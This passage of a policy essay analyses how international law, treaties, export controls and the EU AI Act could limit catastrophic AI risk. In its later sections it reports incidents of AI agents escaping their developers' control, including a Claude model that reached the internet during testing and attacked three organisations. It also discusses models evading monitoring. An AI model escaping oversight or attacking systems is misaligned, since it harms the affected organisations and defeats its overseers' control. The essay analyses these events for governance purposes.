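The lack of an agreed estimate seriously weakens any claim against A. When the court set a stringent standard in the climate opinion, it could rely on decades of assessments by the UN's climate panel. No comparable body of evidence exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, acknowledge that scientists do not agree on the probability of human extinction from AI, but argue that states must regulate the danger anyway. They combine the right to life in human rights law with the precautionary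 principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay preventing a possibly irreversible harm.

The climate opinion, which came four months later, supports them only in part. The court treated precaution as a guide to how much care a state owes under the no-harm rule, whereas Druzin and colleagues regard it as a general principle of international law. Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so the right to life may be more useful to A's residents than to C's.

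Even so, A could not ignore the danger just because experts disagree. The court, quoting the 2011 opinion on seabed mining, said that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The test is also objective under the 2001 articles. It depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a president's belief that the warnings are a hoax would not settle the matter. But if competent assessors in A put the risk at 1 in 1,000,000 and those in C put it at 1 in 10,000, a court might find that A had acted reasonably in following its own experts. The hormones ruling gave similar latitude to a cautious government that relied on a minority of scientists. That latitude is harder to justify for a permissive government, because most of the people who would suffer from its mistake live elsewhere.

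It is also unclear how far the rule covers AI. The 2001 articles apply to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", and the activity itself must have a physical quality. According to the commentary, the articles cover the risk that a weapons depot will explode, but not the risk that someone will use its weapons in a war. By the same reasoning, A could argue that a model is only software and that a terrorist who uses it to make a pathogen resembles the soldier who fires the weapon. This argument is weaker if an AI agent escapes its operators' control and disables a hospital or power station, because no human user then comes between the system and the damage.

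The Corfu Channel rule fits misuse better because it has no such physical test, but it applies only to dangers that a state knows about. States also disagree about whether a similar duty binds them in cyberspace or is only a voluntary norm. Legal scholars have studied how due diligence obligations apply to the use of AI (e.g. Coco and Dias, *Handle with Care*, 2023), but no international court has yet decided such a case, so A would have a respectable argument that the rule does not reach its developers.

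Another difficulty, raised in Chesterman's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), is that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. This is a real problem for a copied model running on servers in several countries, but less of one for the original training run, which takes place in large data centres on some state's territory. If A let a developer release a dangerous model for anyone to download, C could base its claim on that decision without having to trace every copy.

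States could remove most of this uncertainty by declaring that the no-harm rule covers frontier AI. They could do so without agreeing on a tolerable risk level, though A would have an obvious reason to refuse to join the declaration.

### Courts that need consent and harm that nobody can repair

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Canada agreed to the Trail Smelter arbitration, and Argentina could sue Uruguay because a river treaty gave the court jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China does not accept it either. C would probably have no court in which to sue either of the leading AI powers.

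C could also ask the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to request an advisory opinion from the court. Small island states led the campaign for the climate opinion, which the court delivered a little over two years after the Assembly's request. An opinion on AI would not bind A, but it could settle whether the no-harm rule applies and make it harder for A to deny that it does. The court also held that every state has a legal interest in protecting the climate, so any state can demand that another stop a breach. If the court took the same view of global AI risks, C could make that demand of A without showing that it was in more danger than other states.

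The 2001 articles contain a milder procedure for disputes that negotiation fails to resolve. Either state could require an impartial fact-finding commission. Each would choose one member, and those two would choose a chair from a third country. If a state refused to appoint anyone, the UN Secretary-General could appoint a single person to serve as the commission. The states would have to consider the findings in good faith but need not follow them. A government that rejects foreign judges might find this tolerable, although the commission would be of little use if A withheld all its test results.

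The usual remedies also work poorly after a catastrophe. A state that breaks international law must restore what it destroyed or pay for it. Neither is possible if most of the victims are dead and A's government has collapsed. Strict liability would not solve this. *Standards of Liability*, a chapter on environmental harm, explains that strict liability requires proof of causation but not of fault. A would therefore have to pay for an accident even if it had been careful, which might encourage caution about accidents it could afford, but would do much less to prevent one that left nobody to claim the money.

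The better reply is that the no-harm rule applies before any harm occurs. If A approved a dangerous system without proper care, it would already be in breach, and C could demand that it stop. The International Court of Justice has said that stopping a breach may require a state to revoke administrative measures, which for AI could mean cancelling a permit. Where the court has jurisdiction, it can also order a state not to proceed while a case is pending. These remedies suit an irreversible danger, but they reduce the risk only if C learns about the system in time and A obeys.

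### A limit as evidence of due care

A numerical limit could make the duty of care more precise, even for a state that rejected the limit. The ICJ said that states may find the standard of care in treaties and non-binding norms. It also considered that a state fully complying with the climate treaties has, for now, probably met most of its duties under customary law. A state outside those treaties must cooperate in an equivalent way, or it bears the full burden of showing that its policies comply with customary law.

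Suppose many states adopted a limit of 1 in 100,000, and A stayed out and ran systems at a risk of 1 in 10,000. The treaty would not bind A, but C could argue by analogy that A now had to show why ten times the agreed risk was consistent with due care. The Seoul commitments might already have a modest effect of this kind, since a government that let a company break them would be expected to explain why.

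The court also said that states do not have to conclude climate treaties but must make good-faith efforts towards collective action. They cannot present their actions as an "entirely voluntary contribution" that nobody may examine. If that duty extended to AI, Trump's statement that his country wanted no part of international control would be hard to reconcile with it.

The strength of C's argument would depend on which states had adopted the limit. A treaty among states without developers would be weak evidence of what A could reasonably do, because those states would have given up almost nothing by accepting the limit. If B signed, C's argument would be much stronger, because a government in A's position would have shown that it could meet the limit.

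## Reciprocity and sovereignty as membership

The no-harm rule concerns what A owes to other states, so it may not persuade a government that cares only about its own residents. Two other replies to the sovereignty objection appeal to A's own position. The first is that a state signing a treaty is using its sovereignty rather than giving it up. The second is that A gains some control over B's conduct in return for giving up some control over its own.

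### A ship at the Kiel Canal

In March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, an English steamship on charter to a French company, reached the Kiel Canal in northern Germany with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for Poland. Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia and had banned the transit of arms to either side, so canal officials turned the ship away, and it lost thirteen days going round Denmark. But the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany had signed in 1919, required it to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with Germany.

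Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany, which argued that it could not renounce its rights as a neutral in advance because they were an essential part of its sovereignty. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument in the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). It accepted that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but denied that a state gives up its sovereignty by signing one, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". Germany had to pay about 140,749 French francs in damages, according to TIME.

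This reasoning refutes the claim that a global risk limit is incompatible with sovereignty as such. A state that couldn't bind itself would have less authority than one that could, much as a person would struggle to borrow money if no court would hold them to a contract. In law, the reasoning covers all three powers, since a state may agree to share the power to choose the risk level, judge compliance or even enforce the limit. But it shows only that A may sign the treaty. A's government could accept the whole ruling and still think the treaty a bad bargain.

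The ruling also gives a cautious state some protection. The court said judges should read a clause that limits sovereignty narrowly when its meaning is in doubt, but not so narrowly that they contradict its plain terms. Schücking (1923), the dissenting German judge, wanted a stronger rule under which rights granted by such a clause would limit sovereignty as little as possible. Even on the majority's approach, a vague promise to "cooperate on safety" should not empower inspectors to close a data centre in A. Negotiators who want inspectors to have that power would have to write it into the treaty.

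### Why the Chayeses expect states to comply

Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, took the argument further in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They held that sovereignty now consists in "membership in reasonably good standing" (quoted in Perez, 1996, *Who Killed Sovereignty*) in the systems of treaties and organisations that run much of international life, rather than in freedom to act alone. On this view, if A stayed outside an AI treaty, it would keep its formal independence but lose its say over decisions that affect it.

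The argument depends on states caring enough about their standing to keep their promises. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, had already admitted that nobody can measure how often they do. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and give three reasons for it:

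- **Efficiency.** Governments have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so officials normally follow the rule. An official who wants to break it openly has a lot of persuading to do.
- **Interests.** A state need not sign a treaty that doesn't suit it. Before the 1985 ozone convention, the State Department cleared the American position with eight other agencies and a White House council. Such bargaining, at home and then abroad, can also change what a government thinks its interests are.
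- **Norms.** Officials generally accept that treaties oblige them. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded with some military or political move. The same system built in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have damaged relations across the board.

Chayes and Chayes think that few treaty breaches are deliberate. More often, the wording is unclear, the state lacks the means to comply, or the change takes time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Chayes and Chayes think the best response is to help the state and make it explain itself, until it must either conform or openly admit that it is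 breaking the rule.

Their best example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, but after years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty over it. In a second case, Japan could lawfully have opted out of the 1989 ban on trade in ivory but chose not to. The head of its environment agency said Japan wanted to avoid isolation.

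Both cases support the claim that standing matters, but neither government yielded to persuasion alone. The United States had tied progress on further arms agreements to the radar, and it had hinted at trade sanctions over ivory. North Korea is a harder case for the Chayeses, who cited it as proof that even a "hermit state" could not wholly resist pressure from a treaty regime. In 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice hours before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactors in return for safer ones. But it left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

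In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain high compliance more generally by arguing that most treaties require little. They imagine a school board member who finds that an orchestra makes no more mistakes after losing three-quarters of its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra switched to easier music. States similarly avoid promises they expect to break, so a good record on easy treaties is weak evidence that they would comply with hard ones.

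They measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to protect a 5% cut. Even the threat of a permanent return to the old tariffs could not protect a cut of more than about 37%. The same reasoning applies to AI, though the figures don't. An agreement to publish safety reports would be shallow. A rule that made A cut its risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 would be about as deep as a treaty can be, and A's good standing probably wouldn't be enough to sustain it.

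The Chayeses' argument is therefore most useful on the second of the three powers. It gives A a reason to report, answer questions and let others judge its conduct, because a state in good standing must do these things anyway. It supports a common level of risk only once the parties have negotiated one, and it doesn't support an outside enforcer, since the Chayeses consider coercion costly and rarely effective. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* goes a little further and explores whether too much outside enforcement crowds out cooperation that states would have kept up by themselves.

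### What A gets from B

Reciprocity gives A a more concrete reason to accept a limit. Suppose again that A and B each run frontier systems with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in 1,000,000, and that each could cut this to 1 in 1,000,000. A's own residents face the sum of the two risks. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Risk from A, per 1,000,000 | Risk from B, per 1,000,000 | A's yearly exposure, per 1,000,000 |
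|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither cuts** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **A cuts alone** | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| **Both cut** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Acting alone, A only halves its exposure. Even if it banned frontier AI, it would still face a risk of 100 in 1,000,000. If both states make the cut, A's exposure falls a hundredfold, which no domestic law in A can achieve. A gives up the freedom to run its systems at 1 in 10,000 and gets a legal claim to stop B from doing so. A government that values sovereignty because it wants to protect its people should find this attractive.

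The exchange also changes how much safety is worth buying. Suppose A has 320 million people, the catastrophe would kill all of them, and A values each life at $5 million, as in the earlier examples. A's own cut is worth about $158 billion a year to A, and both cuts together about $317 billion. If its cut cost $200 billion a year, A would refuse to make it alone but should accept it in exchange for B's. But once B has complied, A could save $200 billion by cheating and lose only $158 billion worth of safety. The bargain therefore still needs the inspections and penalties of the compliance games.

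The case for reciprocity gets stronger as more countries learn to build frontier systems. With ten developer states at 100 in 1,000,000 each, A's own cut would lower its exposure by only about 10%, from 1,000 to 901 in 1,000,000. If all ten made the same cut, exposure would again fall a hundredfold. Waiting until more states have such systems would make an agreement more valuable to A, but also harder to negotiate.

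The members have to include the states that create the danger. Ryan (2026) makes this point in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, arguing against a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for democracies to coordinate AI regulation among themselves. Ryan argues that verification requires access to where the risks are, and that states will see rules as legitimate only if they helped write them. In the example, a club that included A and its friends but not B would leave everyone's exposure at 101 in 1,000,000 or more.

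Reciprocity works less well when states impose unequal risks. If B's systems already ran at 1 in 1,000,000 and A's at 100 in 1,000,000, a common limit would require a large cut from A and nothing from B. A would have no more reason to sign than to make that cut alone. State C hosts no developers, so it has no cut to offer. It can promise not to host any in future, which may be worth something to A, but otherwise it benefits from a bargain that A and B need not have made for its sake.

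Where the exchange does work, it justifies sharing two of the three powers. A must accept a common level to hold B to it, and must let others judge its compliance because it will want to judge B's. But A doesn't need to let anyone else enforce the limit on its territory, as long as its own government does.

### Powerful states and convenient treaties

A great power can do without membership more easily than a small state can. Chayes and Chayes concede that stronger states have more influence over negotiations, and their own example fits their theory poorly. The United States sponsored the UN conference on the law of the sea, negotiated for more than ten years and then rejected the result, yet it remained an important member of most other regimes. In the same talks, landlocked and other badly placed countries such as Switzerland, Uganda and Bolivia gained influence only by acting together,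 and a walkout by Uganda alone would have created little need to change the treaty.

The United States has fit this pattern since then, for example by leaving the World Health Organization (WHO) and campaigning against the shipping charge. A warning about lost standing is unlikely to persuade a government that has already accepted such losses. But A's need for other states varies with the subject. A may manage without the WHO's advice, but half of its exposure to AI risk comes from B, however powerful A is. Reciprocity is therefore a better argument to make to A than good standing. C has little to trade, so membership may be more useful to it than reciprocity, because membership provides a vote and a right to information.

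Two American law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, raise a more general objection. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they argue that international law results from states pursuing their interests, given what other states want and how much power each has. In their view, the law does not lead a state to comply when compliance is against its interests. They also doubt that treaties can solve problems that require restraint from many states.

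Evidence can't easily settle this dispute. If A complies at great sacrifice, one side can attribute this to a sense of obligation and the other to A's interest in a good reputation. The Chayeses made a similar complaint about earlier versions of the theory. But a treaty between A and B could survive even if Goldsmith and Posner are right. They accept that two states can cooperate when each expects to deal with the other for a long time and can respond to cheating. Because frontier developers are concentrated in two leading countries, the central bargain might involve few enough states to work, though this would become less likely as more countries began developing frontier AI.

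Their theory also undermines the sovereignty objection. If states obey treaties only when it suits them, A gives up very little by signing one. An opponent can't easily argue both that treaties don't constrain states and that this one would constrain A, unless they expect A to comply and B to cheat, which is a reason to inspect B.

### Voters, unequal bargains and lost leads

Jeremy Rabkin, an American legal scholar and a prominent defender of national sovereignty, is more concerned about who governs within a state. He argues that constitutional government depends on sovereignty. Voters can remove legislators who make a bad law but not international officials, so a government that delegates power abroad weakens its voters' control. A majority in A might regret the risk limit but be unable to elect anyone with the authority to change it.

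The Chayeses' own recommendations give this objection some force. Perez criticises them for wanting international organisations to shield specialist officials from their own governments' foreign-policy leaders, so that political pressure does not interfere with compliance. He compares these specialists to the philosopher-rulers of Plato's *Republic* and doubts that they could settle conflicts over values. For example, some governments supported the whaling moratorium to let stocks recover for later hunting, while others thought commercial whaling wrong in itself, and experts in counting whales could not settle that disagreement.

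Rabkin's objection is strongest against delegating the choice of risk level, because that choice depends on values. It is weaker against letting outsiders judge compliance, since voters in A don't elect the engineers who test aircraft either. Those voters currently have no control over B's developers, and a treaty would give them an indirect say through their own government. That doesn't make an international body democratic, but delegation can increase as well as reduce the voters' control over the danger they face.

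Reciprocity also has an uncomfortable history. The Allies threatened to resume the war if Germany refused the Versailles terms, so the German consent on which the *Wimbledon* judges relied was not fully voluntary. Germany repudiated the canal clause in 1936. In the nineteenth century, foreign powers used military force to make China sign what it still calls the "unequal treaties", which fixed its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. A treaty obtained by unlawful force is now void, but one obtained by economic pressure usually is not. An AI treaty could set equal terms and still preserve A's lead, and China has historical reasons to examine such an offer closely.

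The leader has the opposite fear. Suppose A is 12 months ahead of B when both agree to stop developing more capable systems. A stops, but B secretly continues at its normal speed and is six months ahead after 18 months. Withdrawing from the treaty won't restore A's lead, and if A must first give six months' notice, it will be a year behind when it resumes. B could also gain ground lawfully, by building power stations or training engineers while the limit is in force. In many other treaties, a state that leaves can resume roughly where it stopped, so this is one of the better reasons for A to hesitate.

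### Limits on what a state gives away

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos shows that states carefully design treaty provisions, such as duration and monitoring, to suit their incentives and constraints. States could use four such provisions in an AI treaty to meet these objections.

**Withdrawal.** US–Soviet arms control treaties let either side leave at short notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States lawfully used this right to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice. Such a clause makes a shared level of risk easier to justify, because a state can eventually take back the choice of level. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, it claimed to need only one more day's notice, because it had used up the rest before suspending its withdrawal in 1993. An AI treaty should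 restart the notice period after any such suspension and keep inspectors in place until the period ends.

Withdrawal can't restore A's lead, so early detection protects A better. If inspectors had caught B after three months instead of 18, A would still have been nine months ahead. This gives A another reason to accept outside judges, as long as they have the same access to B as to A.

**Limited delegation.** The parties could fix the level themselves and let a technical body decide only whether a state meets it. But the powers of such bodies tend to grow. Chayes and Chayes describe how the International Monetary Fund's board used its authority to interpret the fund's rules to settle a major political question, whether loans could depend on a borrower's economic performance. An AI treaty could let a party refer any disputed interpretation back to governments before it took effect.

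The judges could work for private bodies rather than an international organisation. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a government authorise and oversee private bodies to certify frontier developers that opt in. He designed this for domestic use, but A and B could each authorise such bodies and agree on which ones to trust. A's elected government could then withdraw its authorisation from a body that exceeded its role, which would answer part of Rabkin's objection. B would want the same right, and each would need protection against the other withdrawing authorisation merely because a body found a breach.

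**Periodic consent.** A limit could expire after five years unless each party's parliament renewed it. This responds most directly to Rabkin, because voters could regularly reconsider the level of risk. But A could use each renewal to demand a weaker limit, and if the treaty lapsed, everyone's exposure could rise from 2 back to 200 in 1,000,000. States may also give up this safeguard later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

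Under the Vienna Convention, a serious breach can entitle other parties to suspend a treaty in whole or in part, so A does not have to restrain itself forever while B cheats. But for AI risk, retaliation in kind is dangerous. If B returns to its old level, A's exposure rises from 2 to 101 in 1,000,000. If A then does the same, exposure rises to 200 in 1,000,000 for both A and C, although C did nothing wrong.

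A might still retaliate if it feared B's lead more than the extra danger, but the treaty should give it a better response. Downs and colleagues point out that a punishment only has to be large enough to cancel the offender's gain, and need not take the same form as the offence. A could withhold technology or payments from B and keep its own systems at 1 in 1,000,000.

This is a modest form of shared enforcement, in which each party agrees in advance that the others may withhold benefits if it breaks the rules. It doesn't justify sending foreign officials to shut down a laboratory in A. A's own courts and police could close it, and that would reduce the risk to B and C just as much, as long as they could confirm the closure.

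## Risk levels set by export controls and market access

Governments can withhold technology from one another without a treaty. The United States already decides which foreign companies may buy the best AI chips, and the European Union decides which AI models companies may sell to its 450 million residents. A few developers decide how much risk to accept in their own laboratories. A state that rejects a global risk limit so that it can control its own risk is still exposed to these decisions, usually without a say in them.

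American companies and officials set part of the risk that even China faces, though no treaty binds it here. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Beijing then began to worry that American companies would build such systems, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed, as Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

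### How American chip rules reach other countries

US export law covers goods that leave the United States and some goods made entirely abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a powerful chip falls under US law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory that depends on American equipment. That includes most advanced AI chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with American tools. A company in Singapore may therefore need a licence from Washington to sell a Taiwanese-made chip to a customer in Malaysia. If it sells without one, the United States can cut it off from American suppliers.

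In October 2022, the United States introduced its first broad controls, restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, responded with modified chips just below the thresholds. A year later, the United States rewrote the thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries to prevent resale to China.

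In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Eighteen close partners could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, faced caps, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none. The rule also restricted exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

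Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, but not its newer Blackwell chips. Reportedly, no H200s had arrived by the following May, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The US Commerce Department had reportedly licensed some Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted the purchases. Lee attributes the restrictions to a debate in China about dependence on American technology. Both governments were deciding how much computing power Chinese companies would get, but neither seems to have based its decision on how safely those companies worked.

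### The rule of November 2026

Washington tightened the controls again as Trump prepared to meet Xi (Outlook India, *US-China AI Chip War*, 2026). Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

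The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 H200 chips reach it. At typical efficiency, that many chips would need roughly ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the point at which binding rules would begin under the ICT4Peace proposal. The American threshold therefore covers many customers who are far from training a frontier system. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the chip research firm of that name.

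The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because US officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. A Malaysian company may therefore need a US licence to install these chips in Malaysia, while an American competitor in the same city does not. All of these countries except Brazil belong to APEC, and the rule took effect on the day Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI.

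The same rule formally repealed most of the tier system, including the special export classification for model weights. The United States has thus tightened its control over chips while dropping a control on the models trained on them.

### Supply-chain accords

Other governments have agreed to some of these restrictions. In early 2023, under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to limit their exports of essential chipmaking machines to China. Pax Silica, the American-led coalition that Jacob Helberg promotes, began in December 2025 with a declaration on securing the minerals, energy and chips that AI needs. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*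 (2026).

These accords answer the complaint that the United States acts alone, at least for the governments that join. Their members agree on whom to trust with the technology, but that does not settle how much danger a trusted developer may create.

### Who builds and how much danger they create

Suppose again that A and B have equal computing power and each run frontier systems with an illustrative yearly risk of 100 in 1,000,000, so C's exposure is 200 in 1,000,000. A's export controls then move half of B's chips to A's developers. If risk rises in proportion to computing power, A's share becomes 150 and B's becomes 50, so C's exposure is still 200. C's exposure falls only if A's developers use the extra chips more safely than B's would have.

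There are better arguments that chip controls reduce risk. The controls may keep the number of frontier developers small. In the earlier example with ten developer states, controls that kept eight of them from starting would cut C's exposure by four-fifths, even if A had adopted them for other reasons. Controls could also lengthen A's lead, which would let A slow down for extra safety tests without falling behind. But the rules don't require A to use its lead that way, and CSIS puts the lead at only months.

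Some restricted chips also get past the controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, or about a million chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. Chip controls also do little to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. According to CSIS, three American developers have reported such attempts.

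Controls may also make B less careful. Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, warns that every control invites retaliation, as when China restricted rare earth exports. He suggests that Washington consider letting China use advanced models to defend against cyberattacks. This might also reduce A's risk, because an attack by an escaped agent would have fewer places to spread if B's networks were safer.

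The control system could still help to enforce a risk limit. A could license chips only to developers that kept their risk below a stated level. The controls would then restrict how much risk developers may take rather than who may build, but A would have to apply them to its own companies as well as foreign ones.

### Europe's power over the models it buys

The EU makes few frontier models, but most companies that develop them want European customers. The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, but exempts systems exclusively for military use. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models and require the companies to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide yearly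 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with yearly sales of $50 billion could be fined at most $1.5 billion. If a fifth of its sales were in Europe, losing that market would cost it $10 billion a year in revenue. Barring a model from the European market is therefore the stronger threat, provided the Commission is willing to deprive European companies of a tool their competitors have.

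Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, gave new iPhones worldwide the charging port that the EU required. But companies can also withhold or delay products in the EU. In 2024 Meta did not release its image-handling Llama models there, citing unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed a set of AI features.

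A developer's choice depends mainly on how much it expects to earn in a market, the cost of making a separate version for that market, and the cost of following the market's rules everywhere. Suppose a developer expects to earn $4 billion from selling a model in Europe. A separate European version would cost $3 billion, and following the European rules everywhere would cost $2 billion, so the developer will follow them everywhere. If the rules required a long delay before release, following them everywhere might cost $10 billion, and the developer would make the separate version instead. If that version cost $5 billion rather than $3 billion, the developer would withhold the model from Europe.

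Some safety measures are hard to confine to Europe. A developer usually trains one model for all its customers, and it can't limit protection of the weights against theft to one region. EU rules on training and security are therefore likely to affect models offered elsewhere. Rules on filtering answers or delaying a release probably won't, since a developer can easily vary both by country.

When a developer withholds a model from Europe, Europeans avoid harms that depend on local use, such as bad medical advice, but not a pandemic that someone starts elsewhere with the model's help. If European rules led A's developers to halve their risk everywhere, C's exposure would fall from 200 to 150 in 1,000,000. If the developers left Europe instead, C's exposure and Europe's would both stay at 200.

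The Act also doesn't fix a tolerable risk level. Under the EU's code of practice, each developer sets its own criteria for accepting a risk, and the Commission's AI Office can review how well it does so. Companies therefore still choose the level first, though the EU has claimed much of the power to judge and enforce.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns harm that happened before release. It covers OpenAI's July breakout and a case in which one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital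 chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies. It also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

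Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing. Stanciuc reports the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This seems the better reading for catastrophic risk, since a developer that sells models in Europe has to manage the dangers of making them as well as selling them. But a court might well apply the exemption as written.

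If the Commission prevails, officials in Brussels will have a say in how two companies in San Francisco run their experiments. Americans who object to foreign control of AI could then cite a real example, established without a treaty or an American vote. If the Commission loses, a developer could run a dangerous model in-house for months with little restriction under European law. Europeans would bear that risk despite having some of the world's strictest AI rules.

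### Limits that developers choose

Developers already set their own thresholds under the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

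OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. During its first stage of training, a model assigns a probability p to the word (or piece of a word) that comes next. Its loss L is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores even though they help competitors, because he considered shared safety measures more urgent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

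Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. It also limits capability rather than risk, and nobody knows how to convert a perplexity of 4 into a yearly chance of catastrophe. OpenAI does acknowledge the problem of competition. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, and says this was costly. Under a shared limit, a careful laboratory would not bear that cost alone.

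Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he had three objections to a limit based on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

- Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
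- A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse and the model was no weaker, at almost no cost.
- A limit on the first stage would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions are sensible, though each gives the companies another measure to dispute.

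Someone also has to check the measurements. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). A recent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how hard it is for the public to benefit from such access. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic, which could remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a fair reason, but a government in C would have to trust METR about the evidence it couldn't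 see.

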